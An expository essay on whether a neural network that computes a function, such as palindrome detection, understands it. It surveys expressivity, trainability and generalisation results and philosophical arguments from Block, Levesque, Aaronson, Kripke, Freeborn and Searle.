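# Whether a Neural Network That Can Express a Function Understands It

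## The question, and palindromes as the test case

Philosophers of mind and machine learning theorists both ask whether a neural network understands a function it computes. Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. For many tasks, theorists can prove that a network design is powerful enough, or engineers can train a network until it stops making errors, but it is unclear how much either fact has to do with understanding. Palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, are a small test case. Of the 64 strings of six binary digits (bits), eight are palindromes. For example, 101101 is a palindrome and 101100 is not. If a network labels all 64 strings correctly, does it understand what a palindrome is?

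The perfect score doesn't settle this, because a lookup table achieves it too. A lookup table stores the answer to each input separately and computes nothing. A table with 64 rows can classify every six-bit string correctly, but it has no row for the four-bit string 1001. The network might work like such a table, or it might work in some other way, as people have suspected of the small network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained on this task in 1986.

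### Functions, networks and training

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to each input. The definition does not specify how to get from the input to the output. A table of 64 rows and a person who checks the two ends of a string against each other compute the same function by different methods, and much of the dispute about understanding is about whether the method matters.

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind, the feed-forward network, six bits enter as six numbers x₁ to x₆. Hidden units sit between the input and the output. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes on a transformed value f(w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + b). The function f could, for example, turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. An output unit then combines the hidden units' values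 into an answer. Once the design sets the number of units and how they connect, the weights determine which function the network computes.

A program can find the weights by gradient descent, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It usually starts from random weights. It runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats these steps thousands of times. To check whether the network has done more than memorize the examples, researchers hold some back and test the network on those. With the 64 six-bit strings, one might train on 48 and hold out 16.

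Recurrent networks are one of the two designs that matter most for strings. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a state, which is a list of numbers, from each step to the next. It updates the state with the same weights at every step, so it can take strings of any length.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position draws on others through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on what the positions contain. Because an average ignores order, most transformers also receive a positional encoding, extra numbers that mark where each symbol stands. Recurrent networks, an older design, often did better than transformers in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), which compared them on many formal languages, precisely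 defined sets of strings such as all palindromes over 0 and 1.

### Four claims that run together

Someone who reports that a network "can do" palindromes may mean any of the following.

- The design can express the function: some setting of its weights computes it, whether or not training would find that setting.
- The network learns the function: training on examples brings its weights to a setting that computes the function on the inputs in question.
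- The network generalises: it gives correct outputs on inputs that were not in the training data. Length generalisation is the special case where the new inputs are longer than any in training.
- The network understands the function. This is the property in dispute, and philosophers disagree about whether it takes correct behaviour, the right kind of inner process, or something else again.

It is easy to show by hand that a network can express the function that detects six-bit palindromes. One such network has a hidden unit for each of the eight palindromes. The unit for 101101 has weight +1 wherever that string has a 1, weight −1 wherever it has a 0, and a constant of −3. Its sum is 1 for 101101 and zero or less for every other string. Since f turns negative sums into zero, the unit outputs 1 for 101101 and 0 for every other string. The outputs of the eight units add up to 1 for palindromes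 and 0 for all other strings.

That network is the same lookup table, written in weights. The same construction works for any yes-or-no function on bit strings of a fixed length, so a large enough feed-forward network can express any such function. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) starts from this well-known fact and adds that the naive construction grows exponentially with the length of the input. For palindromes, it takes 1,024 hidden units at 20 bits and more than a million at 40.

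Theorists usually ask for more than success at one input size. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that a large enough model may simply memorise a table for any one size, so the theories it compares concern a single transformer of fixed size that has to work at every length. A proof that such a transformer exists rules out a plain table, since no finite table covers infinitely many strings. But the proof still concerns possible weights, not weights that anyone has obtained by training.

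The literature uses "represent" in two senses. *Understanding as generalization not just representation*, a comment by Phillips from the 1990s, discusses Halford and Wilson's proposal that a model represents a relation when it gives the right outputs for every question the relation settles. Other authors call the pattern of values inside a running network its representation. It is safer to use "express" for what a network can compute under some setting of its weights and "internal representation" for its inner states.

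Phillips's own argument depends on the difference between expressing and generalising. Halford and Wilson had rejected a network model of how children understand a balance scale, arguing that it could not answer certain questions about missing weights and distances. Phillips replied that a feed-forward network can approximate any function, so with enough training it could answer those too. Any good objection had to be that the network needed far more training than children get.

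Parity is the standard example of a function that a network can express but fail to learn. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so the parity of 101100 is 1 and that of 101101 is 0. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 eight-bit examples of parity. There are 256 eight-bit strings, so each one appeared in the training set about 256 times. Across five runs, final accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

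The two transformers differ in details such as positional encoding, but those differences can hardly explain a failure at eight bits. One layer of attention can average the bits to get the share of 1s, and a few hidden units can turn the nine possible shares into "odd" or "even". So suitable weights exist, but training did not reach them. Altabaa and colleagues likewise attribute the failure more to learning and optimisation than to limits on what the network can express.

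*Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) reports training recurrent networks with an added memory on marked palindromes, strings that consist of a first half, a marker and the first half reversed. The networks learned the language in three of 90 trials and typically scored 0% in the others. The three successes suggest that at least some of these networks could express the task all along. With a larger memory, training on the same task worked almost every time.

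Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, call this the expressivity–trainability gap. They demonstrate it by translating an algorithm directly into a network's weights, without training, and comparing the result with what training produces. One cause of the gap is a shortcut that leaves little training signal for learning the rest of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a task in which a model must list, in order, the nodes on the one arm of a star-shaped graph that ends at a given target. Standard training supplies the correct previous node at each step, so the model can find every node after the first choice by looking up a single connection. The models learned this lookup but picked the arm at random. When Frydenlund hid some of the previous nodes during training, models learned the task on small graphs.

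A failure to learn therefore depends on both a network's design and how it is trained. Sometimes training can be proved to succeed. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity in a single pass, but *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds a one-layer solution if the training examples write out the intermediate steps. For a simplified transformer with one layer of "linear" attention, *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best available weights. It also gives a checkable condition on the data under which all best-fitting weights compute the same function on every input. Both guarantees apply only to that simplified design. More commonly, a network can learn less from a given starting point than it can express, as *Constructive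 Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) notes about its own existence proofs.

A network can learn a task on one kind of input without generalising to others. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained transformers of about a million weights on strings of correctly nested brackets. The task was to output the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. When all the training strings had 32 pairs of brackets and a depth of 16, the networks were right on 99.8% of new strings of the same length and depth. Accuracy fell to 34.9% on strings of the same depth but other lengths, and to 0.0% on strings of the same length but other depths.

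The 99.8% already shows some generalisation, since those strings were new. But a claim that a network generalises is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. New strings of the same kind as the training data are an easy test. Longer strings are a harder one, and even successful networks tend to fail eventually as length increases. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), transformers with ample capacity to express the solution may generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, and then degrade. How far a network generalises also depends on its design. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network with a built-in rule that passes information between neighbouring positions in the same way everywhere. After training on parity with 16-bit strings, it made no errors in tests on strings of up to a million bits.

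Any example of a network generalising without understanding is bound to be contentious, because it depends on some view of what understanding is. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on the planet. Its force predictions were poor. The law that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's, and it differed between subsets of the data.

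Anyone who thinks that understanding orbits means knowing the forces behind them will count this as a failure. But Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses, without Newton's law, and it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about them. Transformers can also learn to represent the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that did so when it was given positions as continuous numbers, trained with noise added to its inputs, and restricted to attending to the most recent moments. When it could attend to a long stretch of the past, it fitted ellipses instead. Saldyt and Kambhampati call a network effective if its outputs are right, and faithful if its inner mechanism resembles that of the reference algorithm. In cases like this one, a network can be effective without being faithful, which leaves open whether understanding requires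 faithfulness.

### Why palindromes, with parity beside them

Palindromes have fewer complications than planets or nested brackets. A string is a palindrome if it equals its own reverse. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, also give a rule for building palindromes: the empty string and any single symbol are palindromes, and adding the same symbol to both ends of a palindrome makes another. Neither definition restricts the length or the alphabet, so both cover abcba and 7337 as well as 101101. After any finite amount of training, a network can therefore still be tested on longer strings and unfamiliar symbols, with no doubt about the right answers.

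The rule also requires comparing distant positions. In a string of length n, the symbol at position i has to match the one at position n + 1 − i, so the first symbol has to match the last however long the string is. Counting symbols is not enough, because 101101 and 101110 both contain four 1s but only 101101 is a palindrome. A transformer is well suited to comparing mirror positions, and Hao and colleagues built one by hand that compares them in its first layer and looks for a mismatch in its second.

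Palindromes are rare. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, only 1,024 are palindromes, so a device that always answers "no" scores 99.9% on the full set. A fair test needs many palindromes, along with near misses, which are strings that break the rule in only one place. If the non-palindromes were random strings instead, checking only the outermost pair of symbols would reject half of them, and checking the outer four pairs would reject about 94%. Altabaa and colleagues had the same problem with brackets. They found it hard to design incorrect strings that rule out shortcuts, so they switched to a task that needs only correct ones.

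Parity is a good companion to palindromes because it is hard in a different way. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity. (Some authors, including Hao and colleagues, define parity as the set of strings with an even number of 1s, which only reverses the labels.) Kozachinskiy and colleagues measure this with average sensitivity, the number of positions in a string where a flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of that length. For parity on n bits the average is n, the highest possible value. For palindromes of even length n it is 2n/2^(n/2), which is 1.5 at six bits and about 0.04 at twenty. The average becomes so small because most long strings are more than one flip away from being a palindrome, even though any flip in an even-length palindrome changes the answer.

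The two functions also need different amounts of memory. A device that reads from left to right can track parity with a single bit, which it switches at every 1. To recognise palindromes, it has to store the first half of the string to compare with the second, so the memory it needs grows with the string's length. A recurrent network has a fixed-size state, which suits parity but not long palindromes. A transformer can compare distant symbols directly, which helps with palindromes, but in ordinary training it fails on the parity of eight bits.

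## Philosophical arguments about tables, rules and understanding

Psychologists faced this question when they began using neural networks to model children's thinking. A child who understands a balance scale, a beam with a weight on each side of a pivot, knows that both the weights and their distances from the pivot matter. Halford and Wilson proposed a way to decide whether a network that correctly predicts which side will tip also understands balance.

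### Answering every question about a relation

Halford and Wilson treated balance as a relation among five variables: two weights, two distances and a state (the beam tips left, tips right or balances). They defined understanding balance as representing this relation, which means answering every question it implies. This includes working out the state from the weights and distances, and working out a missing weight or distance. Phillips reports that they rejected McClelland's feed-forward network by this standard.

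The definition has some appeal. A child who can say which side will tip, but not what weight would restore the balance, seems to have missed part of the concept. There are similar questions about palindromes. Is 101101 a palindrome? Which symbol is missing from 10?101? What has to follow 101 to make a palindrome of six symbols? A network with a single yes-or-no output answers only the first. But a short program could use the network to answer the second, by trying 0 and 1 in the gap and keeping whichever one the network accepts. So whether the system meets the definition depends partly on whether that program counts as part of it.

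Phillips replied that a large enough network can express all the answers, but so can lookup tables. Three tables, one for each question about the scale, would meet the definition. Phillips thought the real standard was generalisation from a plausible amount of training, and he asked Halford and Wilson to specify how much was plausible. He pointed to Hadley's work on language as a model. It asks whether a learner can handle words in grammatical positions where it has not seen them before. According to Phillips, feed-forward networks fail this test unless the designer forces them to use the same weights at different positions, while recurrent networks can pass it in a limited case.

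This standard is a problem for Halford and Wilson's own model, which represents relations as tensor products, arrays of numbers formed by multiplying the codes for the variables. They assumed that the right weights and connections were in place. But young children do not understand balance and older ones do, so a model of children has to explain where the weights come from. Phillips presented this as a dilemma. If the test is what a model can represent, the tensor model is no better than McClelland's network, since both can represent the relation. If the test is generalisation, Halford and Wilson still have to explain how their model learns.

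The palindrome transformer that Hao and colleagues built by hand is in the same position. It learned nothing from examples, so it would be a poor model of how a child learns to recognise palindromes. Yet it gives the right answer at every length, and it isn't obvious that a machine must have learned a rule to understand it. Phillips's standard is suited to choosing between psychological models, but whether a particular network understands palindromes may depend more on how it works now than on how it got its weights.

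### Block's table of conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives the best-known argument that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls "psychologism". In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block argues against a refined version of the test, which counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

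Block described a machine that has this capacity. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, and Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth, and it can continue like this for the whole hour. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers.

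Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, so his argument also applies fairly easily to understanding. The 64-row palindrome table is a small version of his machine that anyone could build, and the network with one hidden unit per palindrome is the same table in another form. If Block is right, neither understands palindromes, although both classify every six-bit string correctly.

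One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word that people normally apply on the basis of behaviour. He replied with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play looks brilliant until someone discovers the method, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading behaviour. Block also does not require machines to work as people do. His argument rules out only one kind of mechanism, and Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent.

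It is harder to say what a mechanism needs in order to understand. Block wrote that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he could not say much more. This does not settle whether a transformer that recognises palindromes by comparing mirror positions understands them. Such a transformer is not a table, but comparing pairs of symbols is not very rich processing. Either a system can understand a simple function through simple processing, or it must do more than recognise palindromes to understand them.

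Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A defender of behavioural tests could similarly argue that the 64-row palindrome table's behaviour reveals its failure, because it has no answer for the four-bit string 1001. On this view, the mistake was to test only six-bit strings.

Block considered a similar objection, that people could in principle carry on a conversation of any length, while each of his machines has a limit. He pointed out that people die, get bored and run out of memory. Saying that they could go on forever "in principle" means separating their language mechanisms from these limits, which requires claims about what is inside them. Likewise, nobody has checked by hand whether a string of a trillion symbols is a palindrome. When we say that a person who knows the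 rule could do it, given enough paper and patience, we are relying on an assumption about the person's method.

### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine, since by one rough estimate he considered, an hour's conversation has 10^1500 possible strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. If something could have the capacity without intelligence, the two are not the same.

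In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) thought that we learn little about real behaviour from a book or table that cannot exist. He replaced conversation with arithmetic. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add. Book A is a table in which the reader uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until reaching the sum. It would need 10^200 entries. Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table for single digits and four short procedures for combining them and carrying. Levesque argued that anyone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even without realising that the marks stood for numbers.

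In the palindrome version of Book B, the reader compares the first and last symbols and answers "no" if they differ. If they match, the reader crosses both out and repeats until at most one symbol is left, then answers "yes". A string of 300 bits takes at most 150 comparisons, and the instructions are the same at every length. The palindrome version of Book A, a table with a row for every 300-bit string, would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe is usually estimated to have 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold about twenty billion entries. Levesque used a larger figure of 10^100 atoms, and the table would have more entries than that once the strings reached 333 bits. The choice of estimate hardly matters, because each extra bit doubles the table.

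A full table is more than a device needs, though. It could list only the palindromes and answer "no" to everything else, as the network with one hidden unit per palindrome does. For 300 bits the list has 2^150 entries, about 1.4 × 10^45, which is still far more than the roughly 10^20 numbers that Levesque took as the limit of storage anyone could build in 2009. But for 40 bits the list has only about a million entries, which fit easily on a phone, so the argument from size fails for short strings. Levesque similarly accepted that someone with a device that stored the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers could add two such numbers without knowing how to add.

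For long strings, a network's size is useful evidence of whether it relies on a lookup table, even when no one can test every case. If a device stores 10^20 of the 300-bit palindromes, the chance that a randomly chosen one is among them is about one in 10^25. So if a network of ordinary size correctly labels a thousand random 300-bit palindromes and a thousand near misses, it must be using some regularity rather than looking them up.

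The regularity might still be the wrong one. A tiny program can work on strings of every even length without computing the palindrome function. One such program numbers the positions in each half of the string from the outside in, starting at 1. For each half, it adds up the numbers of the positions that hold a 1, and it answers "yes" if the two totals match. It accepts every palindrome and rejects every string made by changing one symbol of a palindrome, since the change affects only one total. But it also accepts 110100, which is not a palindrome, because both totals are 3. It is wrong on about one in 1,900 random 300-bit strings.

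Some procedures fall between tables and rules. Levesque imagined a Book C that uses a stored table of sums for pairs of ten-digit numbers and carries from one sum to the next. He counted this as real addition, in base 10^10 instead of base 10. A palindrome checker could similarly use blocks of ten bits and a table of 1,024 reversed blocks, and it would need only 15 comparisons for a 300-bit string. Levesque's criterion is whether the procedure extends easily to inputs of any size, as the procedures in Books B and C do, unlike the one in Book A.

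### Whether efficiency is part of understanding

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, stated the argument from size in terms of growth. A table's size grows exponentially with input length, while the number of steps in a good procedure may grow only polynomially (in proportion to the length, its square or some other fixed power). Some critics of Searle, whose argument appears below, accept that a giant table would not understand a conversation. But they argue that a compact program with the same behaviour would have to represent concepts and be able to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it produced that behaviour in so little space.

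Aaronson noted that if these critics are right, two systems with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have a mind because one is exponentially larger. He found the idea extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it. His own, narrower conclusion was that anyone who says no computer could pass a Turing test of limited length has to make a claim about the resources it would need, because a finite table could in principle pass any such test.

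Aaronson's discussion of knowledge applies more directly to palindromes. He suggested that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we may be asking whether they have an internal algorithm that can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, a network that compares mirrored positions in inputs of every length knows how to recognise palindromes, unlike a 64-row table.

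Aaronson also borrowed an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly find the prime factors of 1591. The product relation determines both answers. If understanding a relation meant being able to find every answer it determines, hardly anyone would understand multiplication. Halford and Wilson's definition therefore needs to limit the questions, for example to those with only one missing value.

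Block anticipated the proposal to build efficiency into the definition of intelligence, and he gave two replies. First, he argued that the proposal concedes his point, because a limit on how a system produces its answers is a condition on its inner processing. Second, he argued that the limit could be either too weak or too strict. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough to pass the test, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer problems.

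Block also described a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. This computer might avoid exponential growth, and he thought it arguably had no intelligence either. But he admitted that he had not fully argued for this claim, which is much less obvious than the one about the table.

Levesque ended by siding with Turing, arguing that we should study behaviour because simple tricks cannot produce it once it is complex enough. He and Block disagree less than they seem to, since Block claims that understanding does not consist in behaviour, and Levesque argues that sufficiently demanding behaviour is very good evidence of the right kind of process. Both claims could be true of a network that recognises palindromes.

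### Rules that agree up to length 40

A different problem remains even after excluding every table. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, Kripke asked, what fact about them makes it true that they meant plus all along, and not quus?

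The same argument can be made with palindromes. Call a string a quindrome if it is a palindrome of at most 40 symbols, or if it has more than 40 symbols and its first and last symbols match. For example, the 41-symbol string made of two 1s, 38 zeros and a final 1 is a quindrome but not a palindrome. The two rules agree on all of the about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 bits, so a network that has labelled every one of these strings correctly might be computing either function.

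Testing the network on 41 bits rules out the quindrome, but not a rule that first differs from "palindrome" at length 42. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, makes the general point that no finite number of inputs and outputs can show whether a box calculates a function or contains a large table.

Looking at the weights seems more promising, since engineers can inspect a network much more thoroughly than a person's past intentions. This works for a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, so its weights determine what it will do at length 41. In other designs, the weights may not determine this. A feed-forward network with 40 inputs cannot take a 41st symbol, and a transformer that has learned a separate code for each of 40 positions has no code for the next one. Such a network's weights are equally consistent with "palindrome" and "quindrome", so the question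 has no answer until someone decides how to extend the network.

Kripke thought that dispositions, meaning facts about what a person would say if asked, could not solve the problem even where they exist, because they are finite and include mistakes. Suppose that a network checks mirror positions correctly until rounding errors accumulate at length 5,000. It may be recognising palindromes and making errors, or it may be flawlessly computing a function that differs from "palindrome" at that length. We couldn't tell which even if we knew everything the network would output. Kripke also argued that a machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer intended. For a trained network, that standard presumably comes from the people who chose the task, who intended the network to recognise palindromes.

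The palindrome rule is simpler, which is a good reason to expect it over the alternative, and simplicity may also affect which rule training finds. Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but cannot help us identify what fact would make either hypothesis true.

This problem applies to people as well as to neural networks. Anyone who uses it to deny that a network understands palindromes would have to explain why a person with a similarly finite history does understand them. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, answered that we credit people with following a rule when their answers agree with those of their community. If that is right, we could in principle credit a network in the same way. The problem does undermine any claim that a perfect record up to some length establishes, by itself, which rule a system follows.

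### Understanding in degrees

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) combines several of these ideas. On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model of the target, the model tracks the property without merely memorising it, stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive predictions that are at least approximately right. For a palindrome network, the links would include the fixed code that turns symbols into numbers and the rule that turns the final number into "yes" or "no".

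Freeborn explains memorisation in terms of compression. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Listing a yes-or-no label for every 20-bit string takes 1,048,576 bits. The palindrome rule gives the same labels in a few lines. But a list of only the 1,024 palindromes, at 20 bits each, takes 20,480 bits, about a fiftieth of the full listing. So a table can be much shorter than the full listing merely because palindromes are rare. Freeborn accepts that compression is not enough, and adds that the description must not grow with the number of examples as a table does. The list fails this requirement because for 40-bit strings it takes about 42 million bits, while the rule stays the same length.

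Freeborn also proposes testing robustness by changing the input in ways that should not affect the answer and checking whether the system's answer stays the same. Reversing a string, swapping its 0s and 1s, or adding the same symbol to both ends never changes whether it is a palindrome. The 64-row table passes the first two tests because all its answers are correct, but it fails the third because it has no rows for eight-bit strings. The outcome therefore depends on which changes the tester includes, and Freeborn acknowledges that this choice reflects the tester's interests.

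Understanding comes in degrees on this account, which seems a better description than a flat yes or no. Freeborn holds that the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who mostly recorded where the planets had been, understood their orbits a little, Kepler understood them better, and Newton better still. A palindrome network would understand more as its model became more compact and stayed reliable over a wider range of changes. By this standard, the program that compares position totals has some understanding, since it uses the symmetry of palindromes, but less than a program that compares each pair.

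Freeborn's account is fairly permissive about what counts as part of the system. In one of his examples, a small network learns a numerical field whose zero points form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. A separate program then extracts the surface from the network and finds that it has one hole. Freeborn says that the network has a structural understanding of this fact. But the network outputs only a number for each point, and he describes the extraction program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. His rules exclude analyses that only an investigator carries out, so whether his claim holds depends on which description is right. The same issue arises for a palindrome classifier that can fill in missing symbols only with another program's help.

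Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand things, but in a patchy way. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that they typically rely on many pieces that each work locally, instead of a few principles that cover every case. The pieces may not correspond to the natural variables of the problem, and they may track patterns that hold only in the training data. A small change to the input can move it outside the region where the system is reliable. For example, a network that recognizes palindromes might compare the outer pairs of characters properly, rely on rough statistics for the middle of the string, and handle odd and even lengths by unrelated methods.

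A second paper by Freeborn, *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, explains why this should be common. He compares networks to a student who prepares for an arithmetic test by memorising separate sums. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and many of these are patchworks. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork gives the right answers on the training examples, the training objective provides little pressure to replace it.

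The hypothesis allows for exceptions, and Freeborn's main example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 60% of the possible pairs and at first did well only on those. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. He attributes the change partly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and partly to the simple structure of the task. Recognising palindromes also has a simple structure, so on this view a network might learn the general rule if the training favours simplicity strongly enough. Because the hypothesis is about what usually happens, a single success or failure would be weak evidence for or against it.

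### Behaviour, experience and grounding

In Freeborn's account, understanding requires an internal model. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call such accounts model-based and contrast them with ability-based accounts, in which understanding is a matter of performance. Their example is two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. Someone who thinks understanding consists in test performance will prefer LOOK-UP, but someone who treats performance as indirect evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

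An ability-based account can go beyond a single test score and require correct answers at new lengths, on near misses and on questions about missing symbols. On this account, a palindrome network that met these requirements would understand palindromes, whatever was inside it. The philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar view of language in a passage that Block quotes. He held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning. This view is attractive because it uses the same evidence for understanding in machines as in people. However, any finite set of tests has the gap that Kripke's problem exposes, and the tester has to decide which abilities matter.

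Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that people sometimes add to either kind of account. One is that the system must have acquired its model or ability in the right way. Suppose training produces one palindrome network and a random number generator produces another with exactly the same weights by chance. They would give the same answers by the same steps, but only the first would meet a requirement to have learned from palindromes. Block disagreed that a system's history matters, at least when judging that it lacks intelligence. He held that his table of conversations would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident.

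Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. The comparison seems to add something, perhaps something available only to a being that can consciously imagine things. A person who sees that the halves of 101101 mirror each other may have a similar experience. If understanding palindromes requires that experience, a perfect score would not show that a network understands them. Finding the mirror comparison in its weights would not show this either, unless we also had a theory connecting such mechanisms to consciousness.

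John Searle's objection to machine understanding is broader. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle responded to supporters of programs that answered questions about short stories, who claimed that such a program literally understood the stories and explained how people understand them. He imagined himself in a room, following a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (the rules for manipulating symbols by their form) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

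A common reply is that the whole system of person and book understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Freeborn's account permits this, since understanding can be spread over several components. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Levesque meant his books of addition to refute this claim. Some books would teach Chinese to a person who memorised them, just as Book B would teach them to add. Levesque argued that any book that could really exist and produce the right replies would be one of these. He has a strong case for addition. For Chinese, he conceded that nobody knows what the book would contain, but argued that conversation must be harder to fake than addition because it is so much more complex.

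Palindromes are an unusual test for Searle's argument because whether a string is a palindrome doesn't depend on what its symbols mean. The man in the Chinese room doesn't know that a certain character means "dog", but 101101 has no such meaning for him to miss. If he followed instructions to compare the two ends of each string and work inwards, he would probably soon notice what the accepted strings had in common. But that understanding would be his own, and Searle would still deny that a network running the same procedure had any. On his view, running a program is never enough for a mind, so the network's success on longer strings would not change his answer.

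A more moderate position is that a system's symbols need grounding, a connection to the things they stand for that does not depend on someone else's interpretation. A language model that uses the word "dog" may lack such a connection if it has only ever processed text. The gap between symbol and thing is much smaller for a palindrome network, because the strings it receives are the things it classifies. Someone could still object that the network receives only numbers, while people can recognise a palindrome in print, in speech or in a row of coloured beads. A network that handled all of these would answer that objection, but not Searle's.

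## What theorems prove that networks can express

Block and Searle both assume a machine that already gives the right answers. Whether a neural network could give them is a separate question, which mathematicians had largely answered for feed-forward networks by 1989.

### The universal approximation theorem

George Cybenko, in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (1989), proved closely related versions of the universal approximation theorem. It is about feed-forward networks with one layer of hidden units. Take any continuous function g (one without sudden jumps) of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), each of which stays within fixed limits, and any margin of error ε above zero. Then there is some number m of hidden units, and some setting of the weights,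 such that

|a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘf(wₘ·x + bₘ) − g(x)| < ε

for every x within the limits. Each w·x + b is one hidden unit's weighted sum plus its constant, f is the function that transforms it, and a₁ to aₘ are the output unit's weights.

The theorem also restricts f. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) gives a version from Hornik and colleagues in which f is continuous, approaches 0 for very negative sums and approaches 1 for very positive ones. Mathematicians later extended the result to any continuous f that is not a polynomial, including the one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

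The theorem covers palindromes of a fixed length. The six-bit strings are 64 separate points, the corners of a six-dimensional cube, so a continuous function can equal 1 at the eight palindromes and 0 at the other 56 strings. With ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that some network outputs more than 0.9 for every palindrome and less than 0.1 for every other six-bit string.

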